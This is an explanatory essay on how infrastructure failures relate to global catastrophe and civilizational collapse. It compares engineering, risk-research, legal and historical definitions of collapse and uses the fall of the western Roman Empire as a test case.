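# When an infrastructure failure becomes a civilizational collapse

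## Outage, catastrophe and collapse: the basic distinctions

The word "collapse" covers two very different events. An electricity grid collapses when its generators disconnect and its lines go dead. Engineers usually restore it within hours or days, as they did after the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. A civilization collapses when people over much of the world lose, for a long time, the capacities that sustain complex societies, such as industry, government and technical skill. Warnings about cyberattacks, solar storms and artificial intelligence often begin with a grid failure and end with the collapse of civilization, and it is not always clear how the first would lead to the second. Engineers, historians and researchers of global risk use different terms to discuss whether an infrastructure failure could go that far and what would have to be true of it if it did.

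### Critical infrastructure and its dependencies

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would quickly harm a whole society: electricity, water, communications, transport, payments and food supply. Official definitions vary by country, but in *Critical Infrastructure Interdependency Analysis*, Lewis and Petit of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States find them largely similar. Governments generally mean the assets whose services support important functions of society. Lewis and Petit include hospitals and emergency services as well as the "lifeline" networks of energy, water, communications and transport.

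Each of these systems relies on others. Engineers call a one-way reliance a dependency and a two-way reliance an interdependency. A water company's pumps depend on electricity from the local substation, but the substation doesn't need the pumps. The usual example of interdependency is power and communications. Grid operators monitor and control their network through computer systems that send measurements and commands over communication links, and the equipment on those links runs on electricity from the grid. A fault in either system can therefore spread to the other and back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, cite a 2010 study by Buldyrev and colleagues in which coupled networks of this sort were more fragile than the same networks on their own. They add that the result is about specified models, and that applying it to a real grid requires evidence about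 the actual connections and how they are protected.

Infrastructure systems can be linked by more than electricity and data. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) sorts the links into four classes: physical, cyber, geographic and logical. Lewis and Petit describe this as still the most widely used scheme in homeland security. The passages that Penn State World Campus reprints for its students give an example of most of the classes. A railway and a coal-fired power station have a physical link because each supplies something the other consumes. A cyber link exists where one system, such as the grid, depends on information that another transmits. Two systems have a geographic link if they are close enough for one fire or explosion to damage both. Logical links are all the others, and they mostly involve human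 decisions. For example, when petrol is cheap, more people drive on holiday and the highways become congested, although no pipe or cable connects the roads to the oil industry.

Dependencies also form chains. LibreTexts' *Infrastructure Interdependencies* gives an example in which a power cut stops pumps and treatment plants, the loss of water then harms farming, and the effects eventually reach banking and finance. People have more chances to prevent harms that are further down the chain, with a generator, a tanker of water or a loan.

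### Cascades and common causes

Several systems can fail together in two ways. One is a cascade, which CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, an entry in an online glossary of infrastructure protection, defines as a disruption in one infrastructure that makes a component fail in a second, which then disrupts the second. In a common example, an electrical substation trips and the water pumps stop, so the taps run dry in houses whose pipes are undamaged. The water comes back when the electricity does, unless something broke in the meantime.

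In a common-cause failure, a single event disables several systems directly, without the failure spreading from one to another. If a bridge carrying a power line and a fibre-optic cable falls, the road, the electricity and the telephone service all fail at once, and repairing the power line does nothing for the cable. Rinaldi and his co-authors used this example to illustrate a geographic interdependency. CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure* lists "geographical dependency" as an incorrect name for a common-cause failure, because the state of one system has no influence on the state of the other.

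The choice of definition matters more than the dispute over names would suggest. CIPedia's own definition requires the systems to be in the same location or area, as when a hurricane blocks roads and cuts lines. CIPedia also prints the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which requires only that two or more structures, systems or components fail because of a single event or cause. A faulty software update that disables computers on four continents meets the agency's definition but not CIPedia's own. The agency's definition is therefore more useful for asking how much of the world could go down at once.

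Real disasters mix the two mechanisms. When Winter Storm Uri struck Texas in February 2021, gas production failed first. According to *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks*, the failure then spread to gas-fired power stations, the wider Texas grid, water distribution and the petrochemical industry. This was a cascade, but it began with cold weather that hit sites across the state at the same time. Engineers use the term "escalating failure" when a fault in one system worsens an independent fault in another, such as when a telephone outage slows crews repairing storm-damaged power lines.

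These mechanisms can be hard to tell apart while events are still unfolding. Within about a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email, flights across the United States, JPMorgan Chase's banking services, Apple, Marriott, an internal National Security Agency network and other large American organizations. The Los Angeles Times reported in *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that companies and officials blamed many of the failures on misconfigurations, faulty updates and technical errors. Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind them all, though he would not rule it out. T.J. Marlin, the chief executive of Guardrail Technologies, argued that so many failures in so short a time pointed to a shared vendor, update or dependency. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, denied that there had been a coordinated attack and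 attributed the outages to many institutions patching and upgrading old systems. Clayton's explanation still implies a loose common cause, because if hundreds of organizations hurry to patch in the same weeks, their mistakes will cluster even if no two of them run the same faulty code.

### Four outcomes

The way an infrastructure failure begins does not determine how severe it becomes. Four outcomes need separate names. A severe disruption is a large and costly loss of infrastructure services from which the affected society can still recover. The harm may still be serious, as in the 2021 Texas power outages, in which people died. A global catastrophe is an event that seriously harms human civilization across the world, and global catastrophic risk is the risk of such an event. Researchers have proposed various thresholds for a global catastrophe, based on deaths or economic loss.

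Civilizational collapse is a large and lasting loss, over much of the world, of the capacities that sustain complex societies. Sienicki and Sienicki list these capacities as organizational, technological, economic and institutional, and decline to set a universal numerical threshold for the loss. Their preprint concerns AI, but its distinctions apply to any hazard. Historians and archaeologists, who mostly study the end of single states and regional cultures, define collapse differently. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, so the term includes some futures in which many people are alive.

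An earlier outcome in this list does not imply a later one. Most severe disruptions stay regional, and undamaged regions send crews, fuel and spare parts. Even a global catastrophe need not cause civilization to collapse. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) discusses forecasts of a catastrophe that kills 10 per cent of humanity, and its author suspects that even this would not permanently change civilization's course. The author offers this opinion in passing while checking an estimate, and someone who thinks modern supply chains are brittle could reasonably doubt it, but the number of deaths alone is not a reason to do so.

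Collapse likewise need not lead to existential catastrophe, because survivors might rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki allow that the lost capacities might stay reduced for generations or centuries while recovery remained possible. By their definitions, such a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if something makes the loss permanent. Collapse does not entail extinction either, since human populations live far apart and differ in how much they depend on infrastructure. Some further mechanism would have to wipe out the survivors.

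The list ranks outcomes by severity, and events need not pass through them in order. Something could kill everyone without a period of collapse first, and Sienicki and Sienicki also consider a gradual, permanent loss of human control over the future in which no disaster ever happens. Although one outcome does not logically imply the next, a severe disruption could still have a high chance of becoming something worse. Any estimate of that chance has to rest on facts about the particular failure.

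### The facts that decide between them

Four properties of a failure do most to distinguish an outage, a catastrophe and a collapse. Breadth is how much of the world, and how many kinds of infrastructure, are down at once. Duration is how long essential services stay below the level a society needs. Restart capacity is the equipment, stocks, skills and coordination that people need to restart stopped systems. Irreversibility means that there is no realistic way to regain the lost capacities, even slowly.

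The properties affect one another. CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, observes that a widespread outage is much harder to recover from than a local one, so broader outages tend to last longer. But the properties can also vary independently. A fault might black out a continent for an afternoon, and a small island might go without mains power for a year.

Where a failure falls on these measures decides what evidence a warning about it requires. Someone who warns of severe disruption can point to past outages, or test the equipment and show that it fails. A warning of collapse takes more. It has to explain why the failure would extend over much of the world, why it would last, and why the people with the tools and knowledge to repair it could not do so. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every link of such a chain needs its own argument, and that evidence for one link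 does not support the rest. For the branch of the risk that runs through a catastrophe they write the point as a product:

P(existential outcome and catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given the catastrophe)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and that 1 in 20 such catastrophes would end in permanent loss. The chance of both is then 1 in 2,000. A study of how easily grids fail is relevant to the first factor but may be almost irrelevant to the second. The formula was presented as a bookkeeping device. It supplies neither number, but it does show where a warning has left out a factor.

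The same distinctions matter for spending. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) advises planners to fit their strategy to the kind of grid failure and to how a major outage unfolds over time, because different causes call for different preparation. A generator at the pumping station guards against a cascade from the grid. Installing a second, identical pump controller protects against random breakdown but does little against a common cause, since whatever disables the first is likely to disable the second. Agreements to borrow repair crews from neighbouring areas work well unless those areas have lost power too. Lewis and Petit argue that even in ordinary emergencies, generators, stored fuel and priority for refuelling are insufficient unless a region has also agreed what to restore first and who will move resources where. Measures against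 collapse would have to go further and protect the means of rebuilding, and they are worth their cost only if collapse is a real possibility.

AI plays a part at several of these points. Otherwise unrelated organizations may come to rely on the same models and suppliers, and Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey from the Australian research agency CSIRO, warn that a compromise of a shared model or supplier can expose them all at once. They also describe how automated control can weaken human oversight. A crew out of practice at running a plant by hand will find it harder to restart one. AI may also affect infrastructure from outside. In a statement on the November outages, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, Senator Mark Warner blamed AI's speed at finding software flaws for the pressure to patch many systems at once.

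Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge in *Load-Bearing* that the adoption of AI in American infrastructure is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. How far the resulting failures could go is disputed. Sienicki and Sienicki list dependence on infrastructure as one way AI could cause harm on a civilizational scale, but they hold that even widespread failure would not by itself establish an existential outcome.

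## How global catastrophic risk research sets its thresholds

Researchers who study global catastrophic risk have not agreed on the point at which a disaster becomes a global catastrophe. Jehn, Engler and colleagues, in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, searched a bibliographic database and found 3,437 documents that mention either global catastrophic risk or existential risk. Common definitions in this literature refer to the death of a significant fraction of humanity or to a significant loss of well-being across the world, which leaves unclear whether a long failure of power and water would count. More exact definitions use either damage thresholds, which count deaths or monetary losses, or system thresholds, which depend on whether civilization can absorb a shock and carry on in roughly its present form.

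### Damage thresholds

The best-known figures come from Bostrom and Cirkovic's introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection of essays on individual hazards. They loosely define a global catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, then give two markers. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, is not a global catastrophe. A disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, is one, even if some region escapes it. The upper marker is a thousand times the lower one in both deaths and dollars. For anything in between, "the definition is vague", and they saw no need yet for a precise cut-off.

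By this standard, history contains many global catastrophes. Bostrom and Cirkovic give a partial list of events that killed more than 10 million people, including the Black Death, the two world wars, the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. The rebellion and the famine struck only China, but they can still be called global because China held such a large share of the world's people. It is harder to say the same of the Belgian Congo, which Bostrom and Cirkovic add with a "perhaps". A death toll does not show where people died, which is a serious omission for infrastructure failures because repairs often depend on help from undamaged regions.

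Later writers turned the upper marker, which the book's editors had offered in 2008 as a clear example of a global catastrophe, into a cut-off. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, summarized its definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages "or more", which leaves out the vague zone. Cernev (2022), in *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries*, a contributing paper for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, credited the book with a firm rule of over 10 million deaths or over $10 trillion in damages, and added that humanity could expect to recover from such an event, unlike an existential one. *The future of global catastrophic risk events from climate change* (2022), a press article reposted by the ocean acidification research centre OA-ICC, then called the rule the United Nations' definition. It counted Covid-19 as a global catastrophe because the World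 Health Organization had put the death toll for 2020 and 2021 at 14.9 million.

*Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) gives the book's range as 10⁴ to 10⁷ deaths or $10⁹ to $10¹² in damages. The death figures are right, but the book's dollar figures are ten times larger, at $10 billion to $10 trillion (10¹⁰ to 10¹³). Other writers have since repeated the smaller numbers. The error would change the classification of many infrastructure failures. World output is now more than $110 trillion a year, so a complete stop to the world economy would cost $1 trillion in about three days and $10 trillion in about a month. This calculation is crude, because no outage stops everything and firms make up some of their lost output later, but a month without power would do far more harm than three days.

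Some researchers set the threshold as a share of the world's population instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used 10 per cent in 2016, and Atkinson used 25 per cent in 1999. With about 8 billion people alive, those thresholds equal roughly 800 million and 2 billion deaths, or 80 and 200 times Cernev's figure of 10 million. A percentage is useful because it adjusts as the population changes. Ten million deaths would have been about one person in 180 in 1918, but is about one in 800 today.

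Baum and Barrett object that all these cut-offs are arbitrary and do not reflect any deeper reason for concern. Nothing in particular happens to a society when the ten-millionth person dies, or when the toll passes a quarter of the population. A defender can answer that any line on a continuous scale is somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, and that people can at least check a number. This is a good answer for comparing disasters by size, but a weaker one for finding out which disasters would cause civilization to collapse.

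### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier classified risks without using numbers, by how many people they affect and how badly. Bostrom and Cirkovic draw this as a grid of scope against intensity. Scope can be personal, local, global (a large part of the human population) or trans-generational (future generations as well). Intensity can be imperceptible, endurable or terminal, where "terminal" means the harm kills people or permanently and drastically reduces their quality of life. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal car crash is personal and terminal, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal.

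On a grid of scope and intensity, global catastrophic risks occupy the four cells where the scope is global or trans-generational and the intensity is endurable or terminal. Existential risks are the most severe of these. The grid leaves out a third variable, probability.

The grid captures the breadth of a harm better than a death toll does because scope has its own axis. Its weakness for infrastructure failures is that the "endurable" column includes any significant harm that does not completely destroy quality of life. A two-day worldwide blackout and a twenty-year worldwide depression could fall in the same cell. Duration affects the classification only when the harm reaches future generations, so the grid cannot distinguish a short global outage from a long one, even though that difference may determine whether societies survive.

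### System thresholds

Other researchers define a global catastrophe by what happens to civilization as a working system. *Resilience to Global Catastrophe* (Baum, 2018) quotes Baum and Handoh's 2014 definition of global catastrophic risk as "the risk of crossing a large and damaging human system threshold". Baum explains this definition through resilience, a system's capacity to withstand disturbances and stay in the same general state. A boat rights itself after most waves but capsizes if it tips past a certain angle. On this view, a global catastrophe is an event that pushes civilization past such a threshold, and collapse is the obvious example of the resulting state.

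Maher and Baum had taken a similar approach in 2013, using resilience research to ask whether survivors of a global catastrophe could adapt and rebuild. Baum and Barrett adapt the 2013 paper's graph of total human welfare over time, which shows three possible courses after a catastrophe: humanity dies out, survives without regaining its former condition, or recovers to something like the present. Even in the recovery case, welfare first drops to a small fraction of its current level, which would involve billions of deaths, severe worldwide misery or both. The catastrophes in this graph therefore far exceed the 10-million-death cut-off.

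Baum and Barrett consider Baum and Handoh's definition more meaningful than a numerical one, but they note that it does not address long-term effects. Two events could cross the same threshold, and people might rebuild after only one of them.

A more practical objection, which Baum accepts, is that nobody knows where the threshold lies. The civilizations that collapsed in the past were regional, and none had modern science, global trade networks or a population of billions, so historical data cannot show how severe a shock today's civilization could withstand. Trade lets unaffected regions send help, but supply chains that hold little stock can also spread one failure around the world. He leaves open the question of what it would take to cause a global failure with no recovery.

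Researchers have measured some parts of resilience. Baum cites an estimate that food stocks could feed the world's population for four to seven months, which gives one rough limit on how long food production could stop. He also argues that imprecise estimates are still useful, because planners can often tell that a measure reduces the risk without knowing by how much.

The phrase "same general state" is also hard to apply. After 1945 empires broke up and borders moved, but factories, power grids and universities went on working, so a historian of empires and an engineer might disagree about whether the world had entered a new state. The definition needs a list of the features that have to survive, and Sienicki and Sienicki's list of capacities could serve.

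### The US Act of 2022 and RAND's reading

The US Congress wrote its own definitions, which set no numerical threshold, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 (6 U.S.C. § 821). The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with a report to Congress every ten years.

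The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would significantly harm human civilization or set it back "at the global scale". It limits existential risk to outcomes that result in human extinction. A permanent worldwide collapse with survivors would therefore be a global catastrophe under the Act, although Bostrom and Cirkovic would call it existential.

The Act separately defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", and this definition is looser. A threat qualifies if its consequences may be severe enough to cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure" or significant harm to human civilization. Infrastructure failure alone is therefore enough, without any finding of harm to civilization. The definition also drops the words "at the global scale". The Act takes its meaning of critical infrastructure from an older statute, which covers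 systems vital to the United States. Under a literal reading, a cyberattack that could disable the American grid for a month would be a global catastrophic threat even if no other country lost power. The definition does not specify how long the failure must last or whether it must be irreversible.

The definition can be read more narrowly, because the defined term contains the word "global" and the examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, most of which could harm the whole world. The breadth also has limited practical effect, because the Act requires an assessment of global catastrophic *risk*, for which harm must be global. But the wording matters to anyone who cites the Act as evidence that the law treats infrastructure failure as a civilizational danger. The Act supports the claim that such a failure can make something a threat, but it does not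 equate the failure with a setback to civilization.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND, an American policy research organization, carried out the first assessment under the Act, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They take the phrase about setting back civilization to mean civilization collapse, which they describe as an essential element of catastrophic risk. To show what kinds of harm Congress had in mind, they cite the Act's definition of a "catastrophic incident", which includes severe disruption to infrastructure, the economy, national morale and government functions. Because that definition concerns a disaster "in an area", it is a better guide to the kinds of harm than to their scale.

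They define civilization collapse as a fairly rapid social and political breakdown that causes a significant loss of stability in society, usually accompanied by large-scale death, economic decline and the disintegration of government. They acknowledge that the term is contested, and they draw on work by Belfield, who studies collapse and recovery. The definition does not mention infrastructure, so a country whose grid was down for months would not have collapsed in this sense if its courts, police and ministries kept working. A state could also disintegrate while its power stations were still running. The speed requirement fits awkwardly with the rest of their account, since they include slow forms of global harm and allow that AI's spread through infrastructure could lead to collapse gradually.

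Willis and colleagues criticize the 10-million-death and $10-trillion cut-off because it leaves out harms such as weaker government and a lower quality of life. Their consequence categories therefore include broader well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths and economic loss. In their summary of supervolcanoes, for example, the main consequence is damage to the natural environment, which could lead to social instability, deaths and reduced human capabilities. They keep the numerical cut-off as one measure among several.

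### A state's ability to respond

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer on AI and national security from the Center for a New American Security, ranks crises by how well a state can deal with them. Emergencies call for a local response and disasters for a regional one. Catastrophes demand the highest level of state response, are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and cause large losses of life or economic vitality. Existential risks threaten to overwhelm every state and cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

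This is closer to a system threshold than to a damage count, because the same event can be a disaster in a well-prepared country and a catastrophe in a poorly prepared one. A crisis in a single nation can also count as a catastrophe. The ranking has no clear place for one important case, a worldwide collapse that overwhelmed every government for fifty years but from which people eventually recovered. It would be much worse than the other events in the "catastrophe" class but would not be irreversible. This gap may not trouble CNAS's intended readers, national security officials who mostly need to know which crises will require the whole government.

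### Three test cases

The definitions differ most clearly when applied to particular events. The table applies them to the 1918 influenza pandemic, one year of deaths from cardiovascular disease, and an imagined three-month failure of power grids on every continent. In the imagined case, generators keep most hospitals and some water pumps running, but 200,000 people die in the early weeks.

| Definition | 1918 influenza | Cardiovascular disease, one year | Worldwide grid failure |
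|---|---|---|---|
| Cernev: over 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | Yes | Yes, on deaths alone | Yes, because of the cost |
| 10 or 25 per cent of world population | No | No | No, on early deaths |
| Baum and Handoh: system threshold | Probably not | No | Unclear while it lasts |
| US Act: "threat" | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| CNAS: catastrophe | Probably | No | Yes |

The influenza pandemic is Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a global but endurable harm. Estimates of its death toll vary widely, but even the high ones, at around 100 million, are less than 6 per cent of the world's population at the time, below both percentage cut-offs. Civilization stayed in the same general state, so a system threshold probably excludes the pandemic too. Many people will think that a definition of global catastrophe is wrong if it leaves out tens of millions of deaths across every inhabited continent. A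 defender of system thresholds can reply that the definition is meant to identify a kind of event, not to rank events by how much suffering they cause.

There is also some doubt that the pandemic left civilization unchanged. Bostrom argued in 2013 that the pandemic and the two world wars were relatively unimportant because they barely show on a graph of world population since 1900. Baum and Barrett reply that the right test is to compare what happened with how the world would have developed without those events, because a modest loss that persists for centuries can add up to a very large one.

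A numerical death threshold can also include losses that hardly anyone calls a global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues point out that cardiovascular disease kills more than 20 million people a year and cancer about 10 million, so heart disease passes the threshold every year and cancer roughly reaches it. They infer that the definition must be meant for novel, sudden events, and they note that civilization has continued despite these deaths. Adding "sudden" to the definition would exclude heart disease, but also slow harms such as gradual climate change, which is on Cernev's own list of global catastrophic risks. System thresholds exclude heart disease without this addition, because a steady annual toll is part of civilization's current state. Excluding it on those grounds has a risk, since people may come to treat a huge loss as unimportant because it is familiar. Bostrom and Cirkovic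 warned against letting the study of possible catastrophes draw attention away from actual ones.

Whether the imagined grid failure meets a threshold depends heavily on when someone applies the test. Its early death toll is far below every numerical cut-off, but its economic cost is not, because losing half the world's output for three months would cost about $14 trillion. That figure would be the same whether the world was back to normal in two years or at the start of a famine.

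Defenders of damage thresholds can reasonably reply that the rule applies to the final toll, including everyone who dies later from lack of food, clean water or medicine. But forecasting that toll requires estimating how long the grids will stay down, how long stocks will last and whether crews can restart the power stations. Once someone has answered these questions about the system, the death toll adds little to the case for or against collapse.

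System thresholds measure the right thing here, but nobody can tell in time whether one has been crossed. If power returns in the fourth month and societies resume roughly as before, civilization has withstood the shock, and the event was a severe disruption despite the harm it caused. If power does not return, civilization may already have crossed the threshold, and no measurement would have shown when. The US Act avoids this uncertainty only because its definition of "threat" requires so little that a threat of this kind would meet it from the start.

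Under CNAS's test, which focuses on whether governments can cope, a worldwide grid failure would count as a catastrophe almost at once. Most crises have little effect on governments' ability to respond, but a worldwide grid failure would reduce it, because ministries and repair crews also need electricity and communications.

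## How historians and archaeologists define collapse

Historians and archaeologists study collapses that are already over, so they can see how much a society lost and for how long, but they disagree about which losses make it a collapse. A government, a trading network, a population and a language can end at different times, so scholars who study different ones may date the same collapse to different centuries. *Introducing Collapse* (Middleton, 2017) quotes the archaeologist Arthur Demarest, who thinks vagueness about what is collapsing causes more disagreement than the historical evidence does.

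### Four definitions

Many later writers start from the definition in the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Tainter treats collapse as a political process, "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Rapid" means within a few decades. He calls slower or smaller losses weakness and decline. "Established" means the society had been at that level, or developing toward it, for more than one or two generations. This excludes Charlemagne's Carolingian Empire, which he regards as a failed attempt at empire. Signs of lost complexity include fewer social ranks and specialized jobs, weaker central control, less trade and a smaller territory under one government. Societies of any size can collapse in this sense, including a farming village whose people become wandering foragers.

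Jared Diamond, a popular writer with a background in biology, defined collapse more broadly in his book *Collapse* (2005), as "a drastic decrease in human population size and/or political/economic/social complexity" that extends "over a considerable area, for an extended time". A fall in population alone can therefore be enough. Middleton points out that the states of medieval Europe survived the Black Death despite an enormous loss of life. Diamond's definition, read literally, would count the plague as a collapse, while Tainter's would not.

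In *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, the ecologists Cumming and Peterson (2017) quote Diamond's definition without its conditions on area and time, although these distinguish a collapse from a brief, local crisis. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* keeps both conditions but widens the area to "essentially the entire world", which turns a definition made for regional societies into one for global catastrophes.

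The RAND definition, for which Willis and colleagues cite Haydn Belfield's chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*, centers on "a relatively rapid process of social and political disaggregation", in which a society breaks into parts that no longer act together. The definition gives no figure for "relatively rapid", and it differs from Tainter's by measuring stability rather than complexity. If an empire broke up into several small, well-run states, Tainter would call it a collapse, but whether it met RAND's definition would depend on how much disorder there was during the breakup.

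Cumming and Peterson wanted a test that would work for fisheries and forests as well as for empires. They set four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The system loses its identity, because the key actors, components and interactions that made it that system disappear.
2. The loss is fast compared with the time those components take to regenerate or turn over. For systems that people shape, this typically means less than 25 years, or about one human generation.
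3. The system loses a substantial part of its capital, such as people, wealth, infrastructure or habitat.
4. The consequences last longer than a generation, or much longer than the system's usual rhythms.

The identity condition requires researchers to specify what they are studying before they argue about whether it collapsed. An ecologist might decide, for instance, that a landscape stops being a forest when trees cover less than 45 per cent of it. Cumming and Peterson accept that this choice is subjective, and that a society's waterworks may collapse without its social norms collapsing. They leave complexity out of the test because researchers often cannot measure it.

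Cumming and Peterson's requirement that a collapse happen within 25 years excludes several events that other writers have called collapses. They mention that Detroit lost about 60 per cent of its population over 60 years, and that the Maya population of lowland Guatemala fell by more than 90 per cent over about a century. Both losses were large and lasting, but too slow to meet the requirement.

| Definition | What the society loses | How fast | How widely | For how long |
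|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainter | Sociopolitical complexity | Within a few decades | One society, of any size | Not stated |
| Diamond | Population or complexity | Not stated | A considerable area | An extended time |
| Willis and colleagues, citing Belfield | Social and political cohesion, and stability | "Relatively rapid" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cumming and Peterson | Identity and much of its capital | Typically under 25 years | Whatever boundary the researcher sets | More than a generation |

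### Why complexity might stop paying

Tainter also gave an economic explanation of collapse. Societies often respond to problems such as invasions and bad harvests by adding officials, soldiers, canals or laws, all of which use food, labour or fuel. People tend to choose the most efficient solutions first, so later ones use more resources and achieve less. Economists call this pattern diminishing marginal returns. If B is the total benefit from complexity and C is the resources a society puts into it, the marginal return is dB/dC, the extra benefit from a small increase in resources.

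Suppose, with invented numbers, that a kingdom spends 20 units of grain a year on its government, army and canals and gains 60 units in return. New threats lead it to spend 30, and the benefit rises to 65. Later it spends 40, twice the original amount, but the benefit falls back to 60 because the extra layers of administration interfere with each other. The kingdom now has little in reserve, and outlying provinces get so little for their taxes that they may do better by leaving, so a drought or invasion it would once have survived can break it up.

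In this account, collapse is partly a way of saving money. Middleton describes it as an adaptation and not simply a failure. It can happen without any equipment breaking, as when a city stops paying the workers who keep an aqueduct clear, even though the aqueduct may still be sound.

Tainter's theory is hard to test. An anonymous reader's essay, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, notes that Tainter uses "complexity" loosely, for things as different as farming, fuel extraction and scientific research. Researchers can measure the returns on some of these separately, but no one has a combined measure for a whole society. Diminishing returns also do not determine how fast a society declines. *A Biophysical Examination of Tainter's Model of the Diminishing Returns of Complexity* (2018) represents a society as a chain of energy stocks that draw down the available resources. The model produces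 several paths of decline, and only some are fast enough to count as collapse.

### The western Roman Empire

Tainter's first detailed case is the western Roman Empire. For centuries Rome paid for its growth partly with wealth taken from the peoples it conquered. The emperor Augustus, who died in AD 14, effectively capped the empire's size, and later conquests added little. His successors had to support the army and administration mainly from each year's harvests, and when revenue fell short they put less silver in the coins. Invasions and plague weakened the empire in the second century, and civil wars nearly destroyed it in the third. Diocletian and Constantine restored order, but with a larger army and bureaucracy for taxpayers to support. The empire split permanently into western and eastern halves in 395. The West then lost province after province until 476, when the general Odoacer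 deposed its last emperor.

In 395 the western Roman provinces shared an emperor, a tax system and an army, and by 476 they had several kings. This political breakup satisfies Diamond's conditions, since the loss of complexity covered much of Europe and North Africa and lasted for centuries. It also fits the disaggregation part of RAND's definition, although historians still argue about how many people died.

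Speed is a greater difficulty, because whether the western empire fell quickly enough depends on the starting date. The division and the deposition are 81 years apart, which is long for "a few decades". The fall meets Cumming and Peterson's 25-year limit only if the count starts in the early 450s, by which time the empire had already lost Britain and Carthage. *How Civilizations Fall*, an essay that proposes a rival theory of collapse, starts the count in AD 166 and arrives at 310 years. It describes a series of crises, each followed by a period of stability at a lower level of complexity, and argues that this pattern fits Tainter's theory badly. A possible defence of the theory is that each recovery used up resources, leaving less in reserve for the next crisis.

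Much of Roman life outlasted the western emperors. People in Italy, Gaul and Spain went on speaking Latin, the Church kept its bishops and property, and the new kings issued laws that borrowed from Roman ones. In the East, emperors ruled from Constantinople for almost another thousand years. Cumming and Peterson use this contrast to show why identity matters, because people who speak of Rome's collapse mean the western half without saying so. They also cite a proposal that the eastern empire avoided collapse by simplifying itself. If so, a society can give up much of its complexity and remain the same society.

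Rome's aqueducts were still supplying the city when the western empire ended in 476. Theodoric, the Gothic king who ruled Italy from 493, paid for repairs to them. According to the historian Procopius, a Gothic army cut the aqueducts in 537 while besieging the city.

### Continuity, and who was better off

Some archaeologists think the word "collapse" does more harm than good. In *Questioning Collapse* (2009), a volume of essays written largely in response to Diamond, the editors Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee argue that societies have rarely ended outright. People moved, changed how they farmed or stopped obeying a dynasty, and their descendants often still live there. Saying that "the Maya" vanished ignores the millions of people who speak Mayan languages today.

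Middleton takes a similar view. He follows Yoffee and George Cowgill in separating a state from the civilization around it, meaning the shared customs, languages and literature. On this view, Rome's political system collapsed in the fifth century but Roman civilization did not. He cites the American senate as evidence that it survived. This is a weak example, because hardly any civilization could collapse if it survived whenever a later country copied one of its institutions. He is more persuasive on particular cases, such as the Norse settlement of Greenland. Recent research suggests that the settlers left in good order, whereas Diamond imagined starving crowds overrunning the last farms.

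Tainter anticipated part of this criticism. He acknowledges that art styles and literary traditions often survive the break-up of a state, but says his subject is politics. In one case from his survey, the Western Chou dynasty lost its capital in 771 BC and Chinese unity effectively ended, yet Confucius and the rival schools of philosophy date from the centuries of war that followed. Much of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies whether "collapse" refers to the state or the culture.

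Material life can collapse too. Jared Diamond, reviewing *Questioning Collapse* for *Nature* in 2010, objected to calling a society resilient if most of its people disappear or if it loses writing and government for centuries. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins made a related case about Rome in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). He traced ordinary goods such as pottery, roof tiles and small coins, and found that in much of the West they became scarcer and cruder after the empire fell. In Britain, he argued, the economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came. Ordinary farmers had used cheap, well-made pots, so this decline is hard to describe as a mere change of rulers.

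Another objection concerns whose losses count. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that large states mostly enriched a small elite at everyone else's expense, and that many people were better off once they fell. He points out that skeletons from after the fall of the western Roman Empire are taller on average than earlier ones, which suggests better nutrition. Elites also wrote most of the surviving accounts, so we read mostly about their losses. Middleton reports that many archaeologists accept part of this argument, namely that collapse often hit elites hardest, or at least most visibly, and affected peasant farmers least.

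The evidence does not support a general rule that collapse was good for the poor. Skeletons of people who grew up after a collapse cannot show how many others died during it, and survivors may have eaten better because fewer people shared the land. Tainter reports that the number of occupied settlements in Greece fell from 320 in the thirteenth century BC to 40 in the eleventh, as the Mycenaean palace states disappeared. Estimates of the population loss there range from 75 to 90 per cent, and migration accounts for only a small part of it. After Egypt's Old Kingdom broke up, peasants carried shields while they worked their fields, and life expectancy fell. Middleton himself warns that political fragmentation could bring fighting that reduced harvests and trade.

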